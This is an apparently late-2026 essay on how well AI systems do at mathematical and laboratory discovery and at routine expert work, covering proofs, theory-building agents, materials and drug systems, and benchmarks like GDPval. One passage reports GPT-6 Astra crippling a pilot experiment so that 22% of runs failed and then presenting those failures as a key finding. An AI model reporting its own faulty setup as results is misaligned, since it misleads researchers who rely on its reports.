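Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow, two leading complexity theorists, both believe that P ≠ NP but disagree about how soon anyone will prove it. After a week of AI results in his field, Aaronson wrote on his blog on 25 November that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Fortnow sees no good approach to the problem. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), he stood by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

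Aaronson relies on the pace of recent results, and Fortnow on the lack of a promising method. The lack of a method used to be strong evidence, because people typically took decades to develop a new one for a problem like P versus NP. It is weaker evidence now that Alpöge and Claude have gone from a starting idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in six weeks. But Alpöge began with Stepanov's method, which had already worked on a closely related problem, and Fortnow doesn't think P versus NP has a comparable starting point.

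## Choosing questions, building theory and understanding results

People had already stated P versus NP and every famous problem that AI solved in 2026. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. Many mathematicians would answer that proving stated conjectures is an easier part of discovery than choosing what to ask, building the theory that makes an answer possible or understanding the result.

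### Six stages of research

Liu divides mathematical research into six stages, which repeat in a loop:

1. Discovery: noticing patterns and proposing conjectures to explain them.
2. Problem solving: proving or disproving a conjecture, or calculating an answer.
3. Verification: checking the solution.
4. Understanding: seeing the reason a proof succeeds, its main idea and its links with the rest of mathematics.
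5. Communication: explaining the result to others in papers, lectures and classes.
6. Application: using the result elsewhere in mathematics or in other subjects.

Nearly all of AI's celebrated results are solutions to problems, which Lean or human referees verified. People did most of the work of choosing questions, building theory and understanding results. For example, Erdős posed the unit distance problem, nine mathematicians explained an AI model's disproof, and others applied its ideas to new questions.

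One user's estimate shows roughly how much work the other stages involve. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) reports being about 50% more productive with AI, which can often do in minutes what used to take hours. At that rate, a job that took 30 hours now takes 20. If AI does its share instantly, that share was only a third of the work. The rest includes thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising the results until they are clear.

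### Finding the right statement

Daniel Litt argues that finding the right statement is often harder than proving it. In his February 2026 essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel* (described in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*), he imagines a library that superintelligent AIs have filled with every possible proof. A mathematician can read any of the books but can't add a new proof.

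Visitors to this library don't need to prove anything, but they have to know what to look for, because finding something worth reading is very hard. The library's proofs include one for each of the trillion true equations that add two whole numbers between one and a million.

The mathematician David Bessis gives an example from his own research in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He knew one of his theorems was true as soon as he thought of it, and that proving it would be straightforward, although the details would fill hundreds of pages. He says the hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express.

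The proof can also be harder than the statement. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the proof took another 167 years. Lists of famous open problems consist almost entirely of such cases, because a theorem that is easy to prove once stated never becomes one. AI's success with these lists is therefore weak evidence about research where the hard part is finding the statement.

*A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) takes as a premise that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all aspects of mathematics. In an earlier talk, *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), Litt imagined mathematical progress stalling even so. He called this a story, not a prediction, and attributed the stall to the design of academic institutions rather than to any weakness in the AI.

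### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new insights. Other mathematicians would then simplify those insights, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers will leave no time for this.

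Even a failed attempt can be useful. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He got nowhere, but discovered a rule about differences between successive powers. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, which in turn differ by 2. Taking differences repeatedly in this way reaches a constant of 6 for cubes, and 1 × 2 × … × n for nth powers.

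The letter is mainly about what mathematics is for, so it doesn't establish that understanding is difficult for machines. *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), a pair of replies on a mathematics blog, addresses other parts of the argument. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding is valuable but pointed out that universities and journals had spent decades rewarding people for output. He also questioned the assumption that AI would become extremely good only at proving theorems. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind wrote that if celebrated problems turn out not to be especially difficult for machines, that is itself a discovery.

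### Attempts at theory

Some evidence suggests that AI can do more than solve the problems people give it. Quanta Magazine reported in April 2026 that some systems had formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human help. But computers can easily produce new true statements, and these matter only if they are worth knowing.

According to Liu, Google DeepMind's Aletheia, the agent that tried 700 Erdős conjectures, also produced a paper without human intervention, on constants in arithmetic geometry called eigenweights. Aletheia therefore did both the problem solving and the writing, but it worked within a theory that people had already developed. By October, OpenAI's model was producing hundreds of manuscripts of this kind.

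Liu also describes a case in which an agent fell well short of understanding what it had found. Matroids are abstract descriptions of which sets of objects are independent, and each has an associated polynomial. One conjecture was that every zero of this polynomial is a real number. A weaker one was that its coefficients are log-concave, meaning that the square of each is at least the product of its two neighbours. A polynomial can meet the weaker condition without meeting the stronger one. For example, 1 + t + t² has no real zeros, but its coefficients, 1, 1 and 1, are log-concave because 1² is at least 1 × 1.

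Rethlas, an agent that Liu helped to build, took five hours to find a counterexample to the stronger conjecture. Liu and a collaborator turned its construction into a general method, explained it geometrically and used it to produce coefficients that fall and then rise again, which disproves both conjectures. The agent did none of this later work, but its instructions covered only the zeros.

Pharos, a newer agent from the same group, did better when asked for a theory. In Pharos, one AI agent plans, several others prove intermediate results, and a verifier checks each result before it enters a shared record. Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch used it on two problems, one about stationary geodesic networks, which resemble webs of taut strings in balance, and the other about billiard balls that are single points. Its first attempt achieved nothing. After the pair gave it more material, it reduced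 one of Bosch's bounds from faster than exponential growth to exponential growth in about an hour.

Bosch then suggested that the two problems might fit a common framework. Within another hour, Pharos wrote a manuscript that used the mathematics of Hamiltonian mechanics to treat both as examples of one definition. A human chose the name "collision systems" for the agent's definition. Pharos then narrowed the possible range for the base of the exponential from 1.26–8 to 1.32–3.98, although the new lower figure applies to a relaxed version of the problem. The pair spent several days making the proof simpler and clearer.

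This is the best evidence so far that AI can build theory, but it is one small case, and Liu helped to build Pharos. A person also supplied the hunch that a common framework might exist, which may have been the most valuable step. A good framework should help with problems its creators didn't have in mind, and it is too early to know whether this one will.

### Rating ideas before and after the work

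Most controlled studies of AI-generated research ideas concern AI research itself. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford asked experts in language processing to write research proposals, and had a language model write others on the same topics. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each proposal rated the model's ideas about 5.6 out of 10 for novelty on average, compared with 4.8 for the experts'.

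The team then assigned ideas from both groups at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. When reviewers rated the finished projects, scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's advantage disappeared. The model is old, so the comparison is weak evidence about the ideas models produce in late 2026. The more lasting finding is that even experts are poor at predicting from a proposal how well a project will turn out.

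Automated research systems have to make such predictions constantly, because they generate many ideas and pursue only a few. Most use a filter that rejects ideas someone has already published. Miri Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven existing filters and their own, ClaimNov, on 1,060 proposals of four kinds:

- 400 were reworded versions of 100 recent papers. A filter should reject these if the original is among its reference papers and accept them if it isn't.
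- 400 were ideas from a language model that researchers later published independently. A filter should accept these.
- 160 came from papers in which a reviewer had said that one contribution wasn't new.
- 100 were new ideas to which the team had added one known contribution. A filter should accept these but name the source.

The team excluded 20 of the reworded papers because there were no other reference papers to compare them with.

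| Filter | Reworded papers caught, out of 380 | Good new ideas wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 96% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 52% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 1.5% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0% |

All six filters judged proposals with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the large differences between them come mainly from how each filter uses it. ClaimNov first divides a proposal into two or three claims and compares each with earlier work. Removing this step raised the share of good ideas that ClaimNov rejected from 1.5% to 11.8%. The study covers only AI research and tests whether ideas are new, not whether they are good.

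To collect the later-published ideas, the team had Sonnet write 3,000 proposals based on 30 influential papers. Another model judged that 407 of them, or 14%, contained a contribution that was absent from earlier papers but present in later ones. Language models can therefore sometimes anticipate where a field will go. But many researchers will also think of the obvious next steps after an influential paper, so this isn't evidence of unusual insight.

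### Proofs that nobody can read

If a discovery is a correct result that nobody knew before, a machine-checked proof counts even when nobody can follow it. By this standard, Alpöge and Claude's original 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a discovery. Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, has a stricter standard. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) writes that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture. Cohn is willing to suppose that the proof is valid, but it has had little impact because other mathematicians can't fully understand it.

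The comparison is imperfect, because mathematicians still can't rely on Mochizuki's result, whereas Lean has established that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Many earlier theorems began with "if the Riemann hypothesis holds", and mathematicians can now drop that condition. Nguyen points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. For example, no individual can fully understand the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, because it runs to thousands of pages.

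A hard-to-follow proof can also lead to a better one. *Even more on AI and math* is a computer scientist's post about a problem they posed in 2015 and had never solved. A colleague gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which produced a proof of more than seven pages in about an hour. The author found it so hard to follow that proving the result again seemed easier. The author's own proof took two pages and established something slightly stronger. Knowing in advance which way the answer would go helped, but the author doubted the attempt would have succeeded without years of practice on related problems.

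That practice may become rarer. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Gowers worries that within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously while no human community truly understands it. But AI may help people understand more, as Baker (2026) reports in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* from his own experience.

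An unreadable proof is best seen as the discovery of a fact. Its importance depends on what people can do with that fact, and nobody can tell whether the proof contains a new idea until someone understands it.

### Ability, training signal or measurement

AI's weaker record outside problem solving could have three explanations: models lack the ability, developers have no good way to train it, or nobody has measured it properly.

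The reason to think models lack the ability is that they often do badly even when people ask for these things directly. Shelley and Bosch say that Claude Fable 5.1 failed to find the framework that Pharos found. Cohn finds that AI is much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which are often messy and poorly motivated. Liu lists theory building as an open challenge and thinks current systems mostly stay within the range of known techniques, but concedes that this range has no precise definition.

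AI may lack a training signal for building theory, because Lean can check whether a proof is valid but no comparable tool can check whether a definition is worthwhile. A LessWrong post about *The fall of the theorem economy* notes that AI does sloppy work on tasks that are hard to verify. Rethlas also stopped as soon as it had answered its question, as one would expect from a model trained on completed tasks.

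Developers could try rewarding AI systems for definitions that shorten other proofs. Suppose two theorems each take 60 pages to prove, but a shared 30-page framework cuts each proof to ten pages. The total falls from 120 pages to 50, and a computer could measure the same kind of saving in lines of Lean. But a shorter proof isn't always clearer, as the readable edition of the later Riemann proof is about four times as long as the compact one.

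Models may also be better at these stages than anyone knows. First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős don't score how good a model's questions are, expert ratings of ideas changed once the work was done, and several filters rejected a large share of the good ideas they received. Willison quotes Tao's warning that people are now mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". One informal test may be whether models can pose equally good problems to replace the ones they use up.

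The missing training signal is probably the main explanation. Pharos found a useful definition within an hour once someone told it what to look for, which suggests that the ability exists at least on a small scale. Poor measurement makes it hard to tell how far that ability extends. The case for a lack of ability is strongest for large theories, which have taken people decades to build and no AI system has yet produced.

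Choosing questions may also be partly a matter of preference. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects to treating mathematicians as spectators who can only ask what will happen to their field. Scott Aaronson, who published the essay on his blog, describes its theme as people imposing their will about which mathematics is interesting. To the extent that a question matters because people care about it, there is no independent right answer for a model to discover, although the model can predict people's choice or try to change it.

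## Laboratory science: hypotheses, materials and drugs

No program can check whether a drug slows a disease, even though the question has a factual answer. Somebody has to give the drug to patients and wait. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts this with mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate answer costs almost nothing. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each one usually settles only part of the question. AI has made fewer discoveries in the laboratory sciences than it has produced proofs, and it has been harder to tell which of those discoveries are real.

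### GNoME and the A-Lab

In November 2023 DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 that should be stable. A crystal is stable if its atoms can't lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds, which they otherwise tend to do. GNoME proposed candidates, often by modifying known crystals, and a neural network estimated the energy of each. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation then checked the best candidates, and the network trained on the results. After several rounds, more than 80% of the structures it selected passed this check.

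GNoME's automatic checker tested an idealised crystal, with perfectly ordered atoms at absolute zero. Passing the check doesn't show how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, so many of the predictions are probably sound. But Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Some of the predicted compounds were trivial variations on known ones, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce to use.

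The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory went on to synthesize compounds in the laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* lists it among the studies that helped define autonomous discovery. Its software suggested recipes based on published syntheses of similar compounds. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the product by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays depends on how the atoms are arranged. Other software identified the product from the pattern and chose a new recipe if the yield was low. Its developers reported in 2023 that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 compounds it attempted in 17 days.

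Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. They thought the software had fitted many of the X-ray patterns poorly and overlooked disorder, in which two metals predicted to occupy separate places in a crystal are scattered at random over the same places. This often happens in a hot furnace. Chemists already knew many of these disordered versions, whose X-ray patterns can look much like those of the ordered crystals. The critics believed that about two-thirds of the reported successes were known materials of this kind. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

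The robots worked quickly, but the weak step was checking what they had made. Researchers who interpreted the X-ray patterns disagreed about whether the samples included 41 new compounds or none.

### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist, introduced in February 2025, produces hypotheses for people to test in experiments. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that all run on Google's Gemini. Some agents propose hypotheses for a research goal, and others criticise them and search the literature. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in a tournament, partly through simulated debates, and gives them ratings like those of chess players. The agents then try to improve the hypotheses.

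The ratings rose over the course of runs on 203 research goals, but a language model decided the contests, so the rise shows only that the model preferred the later hypotheses. On 11 biomedical goals, human experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected if all four were equally good. The experts gave its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

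Several drugs that Co-Scientist suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia killed cancer cells in the laboratory at doses relevant to patients. Tests on small clumps of human liver tissue also supported some of its targets for treating liver scarring.

Like First Proof, Co-Scientist's best-known test used a question whose answer was unpublished. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study stretches of DNA, called cf-PICIs, that move between bacteria and can spread antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI can make its own protein shell, but it needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to get into another cell. A phage's tail usually fits only a few kinds of cell, so the researchers wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had reached several bacterial species. They had found that cf-PICIs use tails from many different phages, and Co-Scientist proposed the same explanation.

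New Scientist pointed out in 2025 that Co-Scientist had access to part of the answer in the group's own 2023 paper, which reported that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. The researchers had assumed that a cf-PICI could take a tail only from a phage in the same cell, and Co-Scientist may have done well partly because it overlooked this restriction. Penadés acknowledged that all the pieces were already published, but in different places. The hypothesis therefore recombined existing ideas, as many of AI's mathematical results do.

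People knew the hypothesis was correct only because the group had already done the experiments. If Co-Scientist had proposed it before then, it would have been one plausible idea on a list, and somebody would still have had to test it.

### Robin and the size of an effect

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin to do everything in a cycle of research except the physical work. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The work went as follows:

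1. Robin reviewed 151 papers, listed ten possible mechanisms of the disease and recommended helping certain cells in the eye to clear away debris.
2. It reviewed about 400 papers and ranked 30 existing drugs. Researchers tested five candidates from the top of the list, and a compound called Y-27632 worked.
3. Robin recommended measuring how Y-27632 affected the cells' genes. The activity of one gene, which helps cells to pump out fats, had tripled.
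4. Robin suggested more drugs, and researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

Ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold by Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold by a human analysis. Both results favour the drug, but a company would expect much more from it on the basis of the first. The instrument measures cells one at a time, and an analyst has to decide which readings come from single living cells. Even two human experts can disagree on this, and there is no equivalent of Lean to check which is right. Robin's analysis agent also relied heavily on instructions that specialists had written for it.

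Robin's first success also had a clear source, since one of the papers it found had already reported that Y-27632 helps such cells clear debris. The new step was to propose this kind of drug for the dry form of the disease. Medicine probably has many connections like this that no one has made yet. Ghareeb and colleagues mention dabrafenib, a cancer drug whose action on cells was well understood by 2010. Researchers discovered only ten years later, through mass screening, that it can also protect hearing.

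Ripasudil had shown its effect only on cells in a dish. Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) notes that the treatments from both Robin and Co-Scientist still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### How much of Kosmos's work experts confirmed

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, analyses existing data. In an average run, its agents read 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code, coordinating through a shared record of their findings. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025, *Kosmos*) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing its code or the papers it cited. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

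| Kind of statement | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretation is the part of the work most like discovery, and Kosmos got it right only about 60% of the time. The sample is small, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. Scientists can't tell in advance which interpretations are wrong, so they have to check each one before relying on it.

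Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that one full run did work that would have taken them about six months. A separate estimate, which allowed 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, came to about four months. Both figures measure labour, and an expert might have reached the same findings with far fewer than 1,500 papers.

In one run, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, a state that protects the brain from injury. It concluded, as the original researchers had, that the brain cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then tried to rule out the possibility that the cells were making more of these building blocks from scratch, but the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present, not how quickly cells were producing it. Even with better reasoning, Kosmos couldn't have answered the question without another experiment.

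Later agents work in a similar way. In *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time*, Moran describes Biomni, Stanford's research assistant for biomedicine. In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) tested OpenScientist on five case studies. In one, it predicted survival from blood proteins, and the predictions held up in a group of people whose data it hadn't been given. Holding back data gives biologists a fast automatic check on predictions, but it doesn't show whether the proteins affect survival or merely accompany something else that does.

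### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found, also in existing data, a new family of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues (*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*) had asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. The search took 949 agent sessions and 21.5 hours, without human input, according to Constantin (2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The agents found about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

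One agent made the discovery during a side investigation, when it noticed a series of evenly spaced repeats in the raw phage DNA next to an unusual enzyme's gene. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. Conventional search programs sort sequences by features their designers chose in advance, so they can miss an oddity that nobody anticipated. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) points out that biologists also first noticed CRISPR as a strange pattern of repeats.

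This is some evidence against Thomas Wolf's view that models only answer the questions people give them. The agent had instructions to find something new, but nobody had told it to look for repeats.

Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and they don't know what the system does. China National Radio reported that Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, reviewed the material and called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biology. According to MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, others object to companies presenting AI as the discoverer, arguing that new scientific knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools.

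The agents found the system in less than a day. Learning its function will take experiments on the RNAs, the enzyme and its partner protein, and more computing won't speed up those experiments.

### Rentosertib and other AI-designed drugs

Drugs take the longest to test. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks, TNIK, and to design the molecule. It took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to a candidate drug.

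In the phase 2a trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, 71 patients in China took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

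A drug that improved lung capacity would be remarkable, because existing treatments mostly slow its decline. The trial measured a difference of 119 millilitres between the two groups, but their margins of error imply that the true difference could be anything from slightly below zero to about 250. The trial also compared several dosing schedules, which raises the chance that one would look good by luck. A larger and longer trial is needed to establish whether rentosertib works.

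One successful drug wouldn't show that AI makes drugs more likely to succeed. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the results of AI-discovered molecules in clinical trials up to 2023. Between 80% and 90% passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, whereas about half of drugs have historically failed or stalled at that stage. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug helps patients, only about 40% passed, close to the usual rate, though only about ten molecules had reached that phase. AI may therefore be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, a task for which chemists have plenty of data, but no better than people at working out what causes a disease.

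According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, drug discovery by autumn 2026 still hadn't sped up the way mathematics had. AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed* reported that in November the chief executive of Novartis predicted AI would cut drug development time from 12 years to eight within a decade. That would be a great improvement for patients, but even this optimistic forecast leaves two-thirds of the development time.

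Companies also save time in ways that don't involve AI. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman examines Capable, a company founded on the idea that AI will accelerate drug discovery. To shorten its schedule, Capable built its own animal-testing facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

### The bottleneck after AI saves time

The best evidence on how AI has changed scientists' work comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain and analysed 15 million interactions with Gemini. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and put most of that time back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while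 about 25% said it had shrunk.

Among the scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time they saved verifying its output. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share on verification. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, observes that in physical fields, checking a model's prediction often means doing the experiment.

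Only about a quarter of the scientists surveyed named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble that the team hadn't measured the quality of the untested hypotheses. It's therefore unclear whether laboratories are too slow to test good ideas or AI has made it too easy to produce bad ones. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

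Scientists mostly use AI for desk work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average academic scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Automated laboratories could help with the later stages, but James Zou of Stanford, who develops AI research systems, told Hall that they are expensive and can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

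### Harder thinking, slow experiments or scarce data

The laboratory sciences might lag because they demand harder thinking than mathematics. Kosmos's interpretations and Robin's estimate of ripasudil's effect show that AI has made serious errors of judgement about messy evidence. But both systems, like the Co-Scientist results, relied on models from 2025 or earlier. Models could barely do research mathematics in 2025 but were settling famous conjectures a year later, so their scientific reasoning has probably improved too. These studies can't show by how much because, unlike First Proof, none of them compares successive models on the same unpublished results.

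Slow experiments explain more of why discovery is hard. AI repeatedly produced plausible ideas within hours or days, and people then needed far longer to find out whether they were true. The reverse transcriptases are the clearest example because the same project included both producing the ideas and testing them.

The availability of data best explains which sciences advanced first. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with good existing data, rather than the most sophisticated mathematical models. AlphaFold depended on decades of published protein structures. Weather forecasters also have a long record of measurements, and they can check each day's forecast against the next day's weather. According to Stanford HAI, a system called Aardvark Weather has replaced the entire sequence of calculations in conventional forecasting.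 In drug discovery, companies are acting as if data is scarce. AIAIAI.FYI relays a report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all been asking biotechnology companies for their data.

These last two explanations overlap, because most scientific data comes from earlier experiments. Together they fit the evidence better than harder thinking does. But the case for harder thinking would be much stronger if most of the backlog of hypotheses turned out to be poor when tested.

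The three explanations have different implications for training compute. If laboratory science needs harder thinking, AI will need more effective compute to do it, and Davidson's gap may be wide. Slow experiments affect the gap much less, because it covers only cognitive tasks, but they delay discoveries even if AI can already do all the thinking. The horizon-length argument can be misleading here, because its formula counts only the time a model spends thinking, not waiting. If a model thinks for an hour about an experiment that takes a month, the relevant horizon is 3,600 seconds instead of 2.6 million, which cuts the estimated training compute by a factor of about 700.

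Experiments could still make training slower and more expensive in ways that a count of FLOP doesn't include. Suppose a model needs 100,000 scored attempts to learn how to design good experiments. If a computer can score each attempt for one cent, the scoring costs $1,000. If each attempt needs a $1,000 laboratory test, the scoring costs $100 million and takes almost two years at a laboratory that runs 1,000 tests a week.

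Scarce data also limits what compute can do, because a larger training run can't supply missing measurements, such as the rates missing from Kosmos's data on mouse brains. Once the right data exists, the compute needed may be modest, as it was for AlphaFold 2. Better proposals could also reduce the number of experiments. Derya Unutmaz described a reduction from 50 experiments to five. If each experiment took a week and they ran one after another, that would cut the total time from nearly a year to just over a month.

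## How the same models do on routine expert work

Much professional work needs no laboratory, and a manager can usually tell within an hour whether a report is good, so slow experiments can't be what stops a model from writing a good one. In November 2026, the month Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Epoch AI published the results of testing six models on tasks from its own employees' work. Two of the six, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI capability. Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its staff (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

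These are only the closest released models to the ones used for that autumn's discoveries. OpenAI used internal models for Navier–Stokes and the exotic spheres, and Alpöge had access to versions of Claude that outsiders couldn't use. The match is much closer for some earlier results. Claude Fable 5 found the Jacobian counterexample, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled five of the conjectures on Bloom's Erdős list.

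### Tasks from one research institute

Epoch had published a first round in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and got about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

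Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still call this a failure, because they would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

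In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A careful research assistant would have suspected the set-up, but GPT-6 Astra didn't, even though it had found the short, elegant proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture. Fable 5.1's worst mistake was a graphic with far too much information in it, although the model had many examples of Epoch's style to copy.

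Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and employees now partly automate that step. When the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand parts of his job to AI in February, it failed at all of them. Eleven tasks from one institute are a small sample, but they are real tasks and the graders knew exactly what they wanted.

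### GDPval

Models look better on a much larger test, OpenAI's GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts compare a model's output with a professional's without knowing which is which.

In September 2025, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work on the GDPval benchmark as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. AI had therefore roughly matched professionals on GDPval five months before it settled its first famous conjecture, as people who expect discovery to come last would predict.

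Each GDPval task comes with clear instructions and nearly everything needed to complete it. This leaves out work that office jobs often require, such as finding out what the client wants, tracking down a missing file and noticing that two instructions conflict. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar tests and concluded that high scores wouldn't mean AI could do these jobs from start to finish.

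The company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval, on which GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 rating points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratings work like chess ratings, so this gap means judges would prefer Sol's work in about 56% of comparisons. Astra was slightly worse at this office work even though it is better at mathematics, where Sol had settled none of Bloom's 68 conjectures. Astra may have scored lower because it did less work on each task, taking 24 turns to Sol's 45. It beat Sol by 69% to 60% on a test of business workflows. It also did slightly better on questions about professional documents, though it met every requirement in only 31% of its attempts.

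A model can earn most of the marks for a task without producing anything a client could use. On the professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 73.1% but passed only 42.6% of the tasks.

### The Remote Labor Index

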